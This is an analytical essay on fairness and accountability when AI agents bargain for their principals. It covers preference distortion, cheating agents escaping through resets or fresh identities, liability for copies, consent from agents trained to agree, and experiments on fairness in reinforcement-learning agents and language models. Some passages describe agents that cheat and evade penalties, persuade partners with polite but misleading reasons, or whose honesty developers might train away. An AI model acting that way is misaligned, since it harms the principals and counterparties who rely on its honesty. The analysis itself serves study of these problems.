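Each developer does better by building a bold agent, whatever the other does. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies the same incentive among bargainers who choose which preferences to report. As in the earlier tariff negotiation, each does best by hiding any dislike of risk. When there is one good to divide and nobody may claim to enjoy risk, both claim to be indifferent to it and each gets half.

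A developer can design an agent to really have the preferences it reports, rather than lie about them. Mechanisms that reward truthful reports therefore don't help. Neither does letting the other side read the agent's code, since they would see that the agent really is bold.

When every agent is bold, the shares are equal again, but the contest can still harm principals who dislike risk. Suppose both developers go further and build agents whose utility is the square of their share. Such an agent values half the sum at 1/4 and an even chance of the whole sum at 1/2. Nash's solution is then to toss a coin for the whole sum, so a company that would have been content with half has an even chance of getting nothing.

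With several goods, the contest can produce a more reasonable division. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studied two parties who choose which utilities to report under a class of solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai-Smorodinsky's. A division from equal budgets, based on the parties' true preferences, can be an equilibrium outcome even though neither party has to report truthfully. This offers some reassurance to developers who expect their rivals to distort too. But the result depends on the parties having true preferences behind their reports, and if a developer wrote the agent's preferences, only the principal's can count as the true ones.

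Developers can also design agents so that an unfair division passes the envy test. A platform that gave its customers agents free of charge could build them to be satisfied with whatever other buyers left. None of those agents would envy anyone, but the customers would still have the worst goods. The best fix for all these cases is to apply the formula to the principal's own preferences, perhaps inferred from past choices, or to divide money and computing time without regard to anyone's utility. Principals could still misreport what they want, but developers would no longer gain by building agents whose preferences differ from their principals'.

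### Reciprocity and punishment after a reset

Human reciprocity depends on people usually remembering the favours they receive, and on cheats still being around when others find out. An operator can reset an agent after every deal, which erases its memory of the favour and makes a cheat hard to find.

Memory is the easier problem, because an agent can look up a partner's record, as in CoopEval's reputation condition. It is harder to stop a cheat from discarding its own record. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, steady cooperation was worth at least as much as betrayal if the probability δ of another round was at least one half. Suppose that a cheat can return under a clean identity with probability q. Later rounds are worth 2 each to it if it escapes and 1 each if it doesn't, so betrayal is worth

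3 + δ(1 + q)/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/(2 − q), where q is the chance that a cheat escapes. If cheats escape half the time, δ must be at least two thirds. If they always escape, another round must be certain.

Resets also undermine the method of refusing unfair offers at random. In the earlier example, a demand for 8 of the 10 units succeeded just under 62.5% of the time, so the proposer averaged just under 5 units. But if the proposer can repeat its demand once to a fresh copy that doesn't know about the refusal, its chance of success rises to about 86% and its average to almost 6.9 units. The responder's operator can prevent this by giving the copies a shared record of refusals, or by fixing one random number in advance for each deal.

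When a copy does wrong, someone has to decide whether the other copies are answerable for it. The facts about the software don't settle this, as Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, illustrate with a simulated market. Sixteen founding agents and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning skill served eight customers, who posted 64 paid tasks. The market ran under three sets of rules:

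- Each copy is a new independent supplier, which owes the work and receives the payment.
- The copy is capacity that the original owner licenses. A temporary agent does the work and disappears, and the owner receives the payment.
- The copy is a successor in the same line of agents. The whole line owes the work, and whichever member does it receives the payment and frees the rest from the duty.

The routes and finishing times were identical under all three rules. The rules changed only the rights and duties, and therefore the number of economic participants, which was 24 under licensing and 40 under the other two. Because every task succeeded, the simulation gives no evidence about what happens when a line of agents fails to do work that all its members owe.

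In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) work out whom to punish by imagining identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one is useless, and Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did. The law must then punish both. The paper concludes that the law should group AI systems by their goals, whether or not they run as separate programs.

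Copies that all pursue one company's profit resemble the twins who share their success. Suppose one copy gains 4 for the company by cheating, and the platform fines that copy 5. If the copy has no money and its operator deletes it, the company keeps the 4. If the fine comes out of an account that all the copies use, the company loses 1 by cheating.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued, and an action would count as the A-corp's only if it bore a secure digital certificate. The systems in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have reason to stop systems with different goals from taking control. A-corps that failed to do this would eventually run out of resources. A fine would then take away resources that the responsible agents need.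 This argument is about the long run, though, and an A-corp with few assets could cheat and collapse before anyone collected the fine.

Many people think that punishment should also give wrongdoers what they deserve, but this idea is harder to apply after a reset. Suppose an agent cheats on Tuesday and its operator restores it to Monday's version. The restored agent hasn't done what Tuesday's version did, so it is hard to see what blaming it could mean. But it would probably cheat in the same situation, and so would its copies. A platform therefore has good reason to exclude them all, as a precaution rather than a penalty, until someone corrects the fault. The principal should still owe the debt for Tuesday's cheating, since operators could otherwise escape their debts by resetting their agents. Gurney and Morstatter list the treatment of such rollbacks as an open research question.

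### Need, desert and sacrifice

People need food and shelter whatever else they want, and suffer without them, whereas an agent needs computing power only to run. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that even an artificial person would need no health care, though it might need the equivalent for its hardware.

Developers also partly control how much an agent needs. Suppose two agents do the same job, but one needs 8 units of computing time because its program is wasteful, while the other needs 4. If they divide 12 units according to need, the wasteful agent gets twice as much, and its developer has no reason to improve the program. A claim of need is much stronger when the need is a principal's. A hospital's monitors should have priority because patients may die without them. Even then, the hospital's share should be what a reasonably efficient program would use.

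Ideas of desert usually assume that effort is a burden on the worker and that skill belongs at least partly to the person who has it. But an AI agent isn't tired after working all night, and its skill comes from its developer, who can copy that skill at almost no cost.

Desert can still justify claims based on costs and contributions. In an earlier example, Agent 1 did all the work of producing 10 units, but the standard bargaining solutions did not reflect this. Suppose the work cost Agent 1's principal the equivalent of 4 units in electricity and computing. The principal could recover those 4 units before the two sides split the remaining 6 equally, for a division of (7, 3). This gives the principal a good reason to pay for useful work. It doesn't reward the agent's perseverance, but that seems no great loss, since persevering is no hardship for the agent.

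A person who makes a sacrifice gives up part of a limited life. If Agent 2 accepts B in the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have had from S, but its principal bears that loss and may reasonably ask for S next time. Even shutting an agent down may not count as a loss to it. Arbel and colleagues observe that if all running copies of a model have the same goals, ending one conversation leaves many others to pursue them, whereas if each conversation has its own goals, ending it may end a distinct agent.

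An operator could also create a sacrifice on purpose by starting ten copies of an agent, shutting them down, and demanding a concession in return. The other side should offer nothing for this unless the shutdown destroyed work that a principal had paid for.

### Consent from an agent trained to give it

A person's consent matters because they could have refused, and because the other side normally didn't create their willingness to agree. A developer can train an AI agent to be willing. How much this weakens the agent's consent depends on what the consent is for.

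An agent's agreement can commit its principal if the principal authorised the agent. The agent's training makes little difference to this, just as a clerk's signature can bind a company even if the clerk dislikes the contract. Resetting the agent later doesn't cancel the commitment, because the principal made it through the agent and still exists.

Agreement can also be evidence that the terms are good. If an agent accepts 95% of good offers and 90% of bad ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an offer is good by only 1.06. If it accepts just 10% of bad offers, its acceptance multiplies them by 9.5. Acceptance is therefore informative only if the agent reliably refuses bad terms, which testers can measure by offering it some. The evidence is also weaker if the other side asked twenty fresh copies in turn to get one acceptance. The best remedy is to have an agent trained by someone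 who doesn't benefit from its agreement. For example, travellers have reason to be wary of a free booking agent trained by a hotel chain, since the chain benefits when the agent accepts its offers.

Finally, consent gives people authority over their own lives. Someone may decline a generous offer just because they don't want it, and others have to respect that. If a developer trains an agent to approve of its own deletion, the approval shows that the training worked, but it doesn't give the developer permission. Today's agents probably have no such authority. If developers ever built artificial persons who could revise their own aims, those agents' consent would matter for its own sake, and training them to agree to everything would take that authority away.

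### Companies as a precedent

A sceptic could reply that human societies have already met all these problems. Companies split, merge and outlive their employees, and their founders choose their aims. Yaish and colleagues note that wealthy people hold assets through separate shell companies to avoid tax, which is a human version of running several copies. Advertisers shape what people want, people forget favours, and poor people consent to bad terms under pressure. Societies have responded by tracing ownership and passing debts on to successor companies, and have kept the ideas of equal shares, liability and consent.

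This reply is largely right about counting and liability, and the repairs for AI agents borrow from company law. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company must register each subsidiary, which then has its own legal identity and directors, while an AI agent can create further agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which they act. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than creating a corporate identity. The methods officials use to trace ten shell companies would not work for a million copies, so platforms would have to check ownership automatically and reject agents with no ownership record.

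Companies also act through people whom the law can punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system that could hold only Walmart liable if an employee went on a murderous rampage, and they rightly find it perverse. When an AI agent does harm on its own initiative, there is no employee to hold responsible, only a principal who may have taken every reasonable care.

The comparison with companies weakens the sceptic's case on need and sacrifice. A company can own property, sign contracts and owe damages, but nobody thinks it can go hungry. The good reasons to help a failing company concern its staff, customers and creditors. People already apply ideas of need and sacrifice to the people behind a company rather than to the company itself, and they have the same reason to do so with AI agents.

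### Which ideas survive, and for whom

| Idea | Human fact it relies on | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | None about the speaker | Survives |
| Avoiding waste | None about the agents | Survives |
| Equal shares | Each person has one body | Repair: count principals |
| Division by preferences | Nobody designed them for the bargain | Repair: use the principal's preferences, or divide resources |
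| Reciprocity | People remember and persist | Repair: keep records the operator can't discard |
| Deterrence | The wrongdoer bears the penalty | Repair: take penalties from shared assets |
| Desert | Effort costs the worker something | Repair: reward costs and contributions |
| Consent as commitment or evidence | People can refuse for reasons of their own | Repair: check authority and keep training independent |
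| Blame | The wrongdoer remains the same person | Principals only |
| Need and sacrifice | People have bodies and one limited life | Principals only |
| Consent as authority over one's own life | People have lives of their own to direct | Principals only |

Honesty still applies to these agents because a false statement can mislead the person who relies on it, whoever or whatever made it. Avoiding waste still applies because principals lose when their agents miss a better deal, however many copies took part. The ideas that apply only to principals depend on what a life is like or who has the right to direct it, so records and deposits can't make them apply to agents. These ideas could move to a different place in the table if developers built agents with lasting aims and claims of their own.

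The repairs all need something outside the two agents, such as a register of principals, a shared record or an account that a platform can fine. Agents without a shared community may have none of these. They could still tell each other the truth and look for terms that waste nothing. But if they agreed to divide 12 units equally and a third and fourth agent also claimed shares, neither could be sure that the newcomers weren't copies of its partner.

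## Do trained agents divide gains fairly?

Two agents that meet without a register of principals or a shared record must rely mostly on their training to judge what is fair. A developer can reward an agent for fair outcomes, and a language model may also pick up ideas of fairness from human writing. If agents from rival developers learned the same standard, they could do without much of what a community provides. Experiments give some reason for optimism about agents that learn together, but very little evidence about agents that have not trained together.

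### Agents rewarded for fairness

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn it more reward. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues adjusted the reward to reflect inequity aversion, the idea from economics that people dislike having less than others and also dislike having more. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, give the adjusted reward of agent i, in a group of N agents, as

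rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The weight α sets how much agent i minds being behind, and β sets how much it minds being ahead.

In the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, B gives the two agents rewards of (4, 1) and S gives (2, 2). If β is 0.8, Agent 1 values B at 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6, less than the 2 it gets from S. Agent 2 already preferred S, so the conflict disappears. But the formula uses raw rewards, so the result depends on their scale. If we multiply Agent 2's rewards by four, B gives (4, 4) and S gives (2, 8). Agent 2 then values S at 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 3.2, less than the 4 it gets from B, and both agents prefer B. Two developers who used different reward scales could choose the same weights and still train agents to prefer different outcomes.

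Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use logarithms, which removes the dependence on units. If Vᵢ is the total reward that agent i can expect, agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + w × Σ log Vⱼ,

where w sets how much it cares about the others. Doubling a poor agent's reward now counts as much as doubling a rich one's. When w is 1, every agent in effect maximises the product of all their rewards, as in Nash's solution with a disagreement point of zero.

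The result still depends on where we set zero on the payoff scale. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, we have to raise every payoff, because 0 has no logarithm. If we add 1 to each, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once w reaches log(4/3)/log(3/1), or about 0.26. If we add 10 instead, w has to reach 0.44.

Xu and colleagues tested this objective in Cleanup, a simulated world where agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Apples stop growing if the river becomes too dirty, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. Seven agents with separate neural networks learned at the same time. With w set to 1, they collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. Agents trained to maximise the group's total collected only about 40. Two of them got the apples while the rest cleaned or did nothing, so the Gini coefficient was near 0.8.

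Agents that aim for the highest total achieve only a third of what others do because they have failed to learn, so their result doesn't show that fairness raises the total. Xu and colleagues suggest that these agents couldn't tell which of their own actions had helped, because they were rewarded for other agents' apples whatever they did. In a four-agent version of Cleanup, Kim and Sycara found that agents trained on the group's average reward earned about as much as agents trained with their fair method.

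That method changes how agents learn rather than what reward they receive. At each step, an agent calculates two gradients. One is the direction in which changing its program would most increase its own reward, and the other is the direction that would most increase the group's average reward. If the two conflict, an agent whose reward is below the average follows its own gradient, minus the part that would lower the group's average. An agent whose reward is above the average follows the group's gradient, minus the part that would lower its own reward.

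Suppose an agent's program has two adjustable numbers, the gradient of its own reward is (2, 0), and the gradient of the group's average reward is (−1, 1). If the agent is behind, it moves in the direction (1, 1), which increases its own reward and, for a small step, leaves the group's average unchanged. If it is ahead, it moves in the direction (0, 1), which increases the group's average without reducing its own reward.

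Kim and Sycara tested the method in Cleanup, Harvest and Unfair Coins. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Some agents started closer to the apples than others. Unfair Coins is a version of the Coin Game in which 15 out of 16 coins are green, which favours the green agent. Inequity-averse agents failed to learn Cleanup, where they had to clean for the group's benefit before anyone could earn much. In Harvest they had the most equal rewards of any method, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087, but they earned little, so measures of equality can make a poor result look good.

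Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built agents on Rawls's maximin rule. Four agents gather berries from allotments, some richer than others, and can eat the berries or throw them to each other. After every action, an agent checks the well-being of the worst-off agent, measured by how long it could survive on its health and stored berries. The acting agent receives a reward of 0.4 if it raised the lowest well-being and loses 0.4 if it could have done so but didn't. To keep the comparison fair, Woodgate and colleagues reduced these agents' rewards for finding and eating berries.

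The maximin agents learned to throw berries to struggling neighbours when their own health was good. The worst-off agent's well-being averaged 10.82, compared with 7.18 among agents without the maximin rule, and the group's total well-being was 59.8, compared with 51.5. The fewest berries any agent ate was also higher, at 4.50 compared with 3.79, but this difference was not statistically significant.

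| Study | Environment | Agents | Gini without the fair method | Gini with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Cleanup | 7 | About 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Kim and Sycara | Unfair Coins | 2 | 0.474 | 0.010 |
| Kim and Sycara | Cleanup | 4 | 0.558 | 0.223 |
| Kim and Sycara | Harvest | 4 | 0.182 | 0.093 |
| Woodgate and colleagues | Berry allotments | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Xu and colleagues, like Kim and Sycara, used comparison agents that maximised the group's reward. Woodgate and colleagues rewarded each of their comparison agents for its own success and for throwing berries.

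### Partners from the same training run

In all three studies, the partners trained together and every agent in a group used the same method. Kim and Sycara prove that all agents' rewards converge, but the proof assumes that every agent uses their method and that the two gradients keep conflicting. Their agents also share their rewards with each other, which companies bargaining over a price would be unlikely to do.

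Unfair Coins shows what could go wrong between strangers. It uses the Coin Game's rewards, so the green agent loses 2 whenever the red agent takes a green coin. Suppose the agents collect every coin, and the red agent takes all the red coins and a share f of the green ones. The green agent then averages 15/16 × (1 − 3f) per coin, and the red agent averages 1/16 + 15/16 × f.

| Aim | Green coins the red agent takes | Green agent's average | Red agent's average |
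|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | None | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Highest product | 13% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Equal rewards | 23% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Equalizing the two agents' payoffs reduces their total from 1 to 0.56, so a developer could reasonably prefer to maximize the product of the payoffs instead. A red agent trained for equality would take 23% of the green coins, while a green agent trained to maximize the product, using logarithms of the payoffs, would expect it to take 13%. The green agent could easily mistake the extra coins taken for greed, as agents with different welfare functions did in experiments by Stastny and colleagues.

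A different weakness of maximin agents is that they depend on seeing everyone's true well-being. They can compare it directly because Woodgate and colleagues gave them all the same body. In a market, an agent would have to rely on what its partner reported, and a partner could collect berries indefinitely by claiming to be starving.

### Language models in two classic games

Language models from rival developers might do better, because they learn from much of the same human writing. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested eight models, each from a different developer, as the divider in the dictator game. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers gave each model ten neutral wordings of the task, ten times each. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which is the standing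 instruction a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people in such experiments give away about 28% on average. When the models did not split it equally, they mostly gave away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. The exception was the small Qwen model, which kept the larger share more often than the others did.

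Of the eight system prompts, one was empty, three were very short and four were based on those of real products. The short ones made little difference except to Mixtral. The long prompts from DeepSeek and Grok made several models, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, markedly more generous, while Claude's prompt had little effect. Einwiller and colleagues don't give an average size for these shifts, and their account is inconsistent in places. For example, they list Llama among the models that shifted but also say that system prompts didn't significantly change its splits.

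A shared tendency to split gains equally would be useful between agents that are strangers. But even if a hotel and a booking site use the same model, their agents might disagree about what to give away because their system prompts differ. It is also doubtful that an agent should be generous with its principal's money.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, changed the lowest offer a model would accept by altering its internal activity. They had Llama-3.3-70B play the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 tokens. Without intervention, it began to accept offers at about 30 tokens. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it accepted or refused various offers, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two cases apart. The probe identifies a direction in those numbers. By adding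 more or less of that direction while the model was running, they could set the lowest acceptable offer anywhere from 30 to 60 tokens.

Ordinary prompting also had a strong effect on which offers the model accepted. When Fan and colleagues told it to be altruistic, it accepted offers of just 10 tokens. When they gave it worked examples with reasoning, the lowest offer it accepted ranged from about 10 to 40 tokens, depending on how many of the examples showed the offer being accepted.

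A greater willingness to accept low offers, which Fan and colleagues call "altruism", isn't the same as fairness. A purely selfish responder would also accept 10 tokens, since 10 is better than nothing. A proposer who knew this could keep 90, whereas a threshold of 50 would force an equal split. At a threshold of 60, the responder refuses even an equal split. The same method can therefore make an agent submissive, fair or greedy, and a partner can't see which setting the developer chose.

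### Debate, tone and explanation

Real agents can also argue about a division before they settle on it. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of agents debate how to treat eight patients who needed more than their hospital had, which included three intensive-care places, two ventilators and 80 hours of nursing a week. One agent could consult documents on one of six ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory. Its partner either had no framework or was instructed to favour certain groups regardless of medical need. The study ran 600 three-round debates on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

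The Rawlsian measure is the share of needs met for the worst-off patient. When an agent with the Rawlsian documents debated a partner without a framework, the agent's final proposals averaged 0.668 on this measure and the partner's averaged 0.371. When the partner was biased, the agent's average fell to 0.593 and the partner's was 0.061.

Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can produce a fairer joint allocation than either agent would have reached alone. But these scores are for two separate final proposals, which are too far apart to count as an agreement. The measure is also lenient. It counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the required care, so a patient who needs ten hours of nursing and gets one scores the same as a patient who gets all ten.

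Agents given a framework were not the best at following it. Agents with the utilitarian documents scored 5.17 on expected survival, while agents told to prioritize disadvantaged patients scored 5.54. The agents told to prioritize disadvantaged patients also scored higher than the Rawlsian agents on the Rawlsian measure, 0.743 to 0.668. So when a developer says that an agent follows Rawls, the agent's partners learn little about the terms it will propose.

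Chaki and colleagues attribute the lack of full agreement to the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But it concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. A simpler explanation for the biased agents' unfair proposals in this experiment is that they were told to be unfair.

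How an agent presents an offer can matter too. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) borrows two ideas from research on workplaces. Interpersonal fairness means treating others with respect, and informational fairness means giving them honest and adequate explanations. In a pilot study, one language-model agent proposed to divide ten tokens 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3, keeping the larger share when the split was uneven. The study's 24 combinations varied the split, whether the agent was polite or dismissive, whether it gave reasons, and whether the task was collaborative or competitive.

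The tone and explanation of an offer both significantly affected whether the other agent accepted it, even when the division was the same. Binkyte treats respect as a feature of how agents communicate, and doesn't claim that software feels insulted. Reasons are useful between strangers because they let an agent distinguish an unusual standard of fairness from greed.

But sensitivity to presentation is also a weakness. Binkyte imagines an agent that asks for 70% of a region's emergency supplies. The other agent refuses because the request gives no reason, but accepts when the first politely adds that critical cases in its zone rose by 4% overnight. A 4% rise hardly justifies giving one of two zones 70% of the supplies. If agents accept worse terms for a courteous message and a plausible statistic, developers will train their agents to write both.

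### Why familiar games are weak evidence

The dictator and ultimatum games are among the most widely discussed experiments in economics, so models have probably read many accounts of them. Fan and colleagues found signs of this in Llama, using a tool that breaks down a model's activity into features, each with a short label that another model wrote. During the ultimatum game, some of the most active features concerned game theory and formal offers in negotiations, and another concerned descriptions of experimental procedures and participants' tasks. Llama may therefore have been answering as a participant in a famous experiment should, and it might behave differently with a real customer's money at stake.

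The answers also depend on details unrelated to fairness. Gemini was far more generous when Einwiller and colleagues called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin". They averaged over many wordings, which gives a better estimate of a model's usual behaviour but doesn't help two agents in a particular deal, because each has read only one wording.

The money in these dictator games was imaginary, and the models had no use for money. People become less generous as the sum grows, but Gemini gave away a larger share as it grew. The games also had no principal, so they didn't test what matters for an agent in a market, which is how it behaves when giving something away leaves its principal with less.

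Finally, an equal split of $10 is too obvious an answer to show what standard of fairness a model has, if any. Most standards recommend an equal split in a symmetric case, and a model can reach $5 just by halving the number in the question. The models in these studies also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A test for strangers

A better experiment would use problems that no textbook describes and for which common standards of fairness recommend clearly different divisions. Suppose two companies' agents must divide 40 hours of a repair crew's time. Each hour earns Agent 1's company $20 and Agent 2's company $10. Agent 2's company can use at most 30 hours. Without a deal, Agent 2's company would earn $100 from other work, and Agent 1's company would earn nothing.

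| Standard | Hours for Agent 1 | Agent 1's company earns | Agent 2's company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 10 | $200 | $300 |
| Nash | 15 | $300 | $250 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 18 | $360 | $220 |
| Equal hours | 20 | $400 | $200 |
| Highest total that neither would refuse | 30 | $600 | $100 |

An agent that proposes 20 hours has probably just halved the most visible number. Researchers could test this by changing the figures, stating the time in minutes or using a different system prompt. If the agent has a real standard of fairness, its proposals should follow it through all these changes.

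Each agent should say which division is fair both before and after it learns which company it represents. If its answer changes from 15 hours to 20 when it represents Agent 1's company, and to 10 when it represents Agent 2's, it is arguing for its client and has no fixed standard.

Each agent should then negotiate a single deal with another developer's agent, with no joint training and no record of earlier deals. Comparing these pairs with pairs of copies of the same model would show how much of any agreement comes from shared training. In the first round, both agents should know all the figures, so that they can disagree only about fairness. Later rounds could keep the figures private. Volunteers should act as the principals and keep whatever their agents earn, so that a generous agent costs somebody money. Researchers could also test agents trained by reward in cross-play.

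Some agents should also argue for whichever standard gives them the largest gain, politely and with a plausible reason. They would appeal to the highest total when on Agent 1's side and to equal gains when on Agent 2's.

If honest agents from different developers nearly all proposed between 15 and 18 hours, training on human writing would have given them a common standard that is good enough for most deals. If one developer's agents proposed 10 hours and another's proposed 20, they would have a serious disagreement that the equal splits in the dictator game did not reveal. If agents that argued for whatever gained them the most did better than the honest ones, developers would have reason to train the honesty out of their agents, even if all the honest agents agreed.
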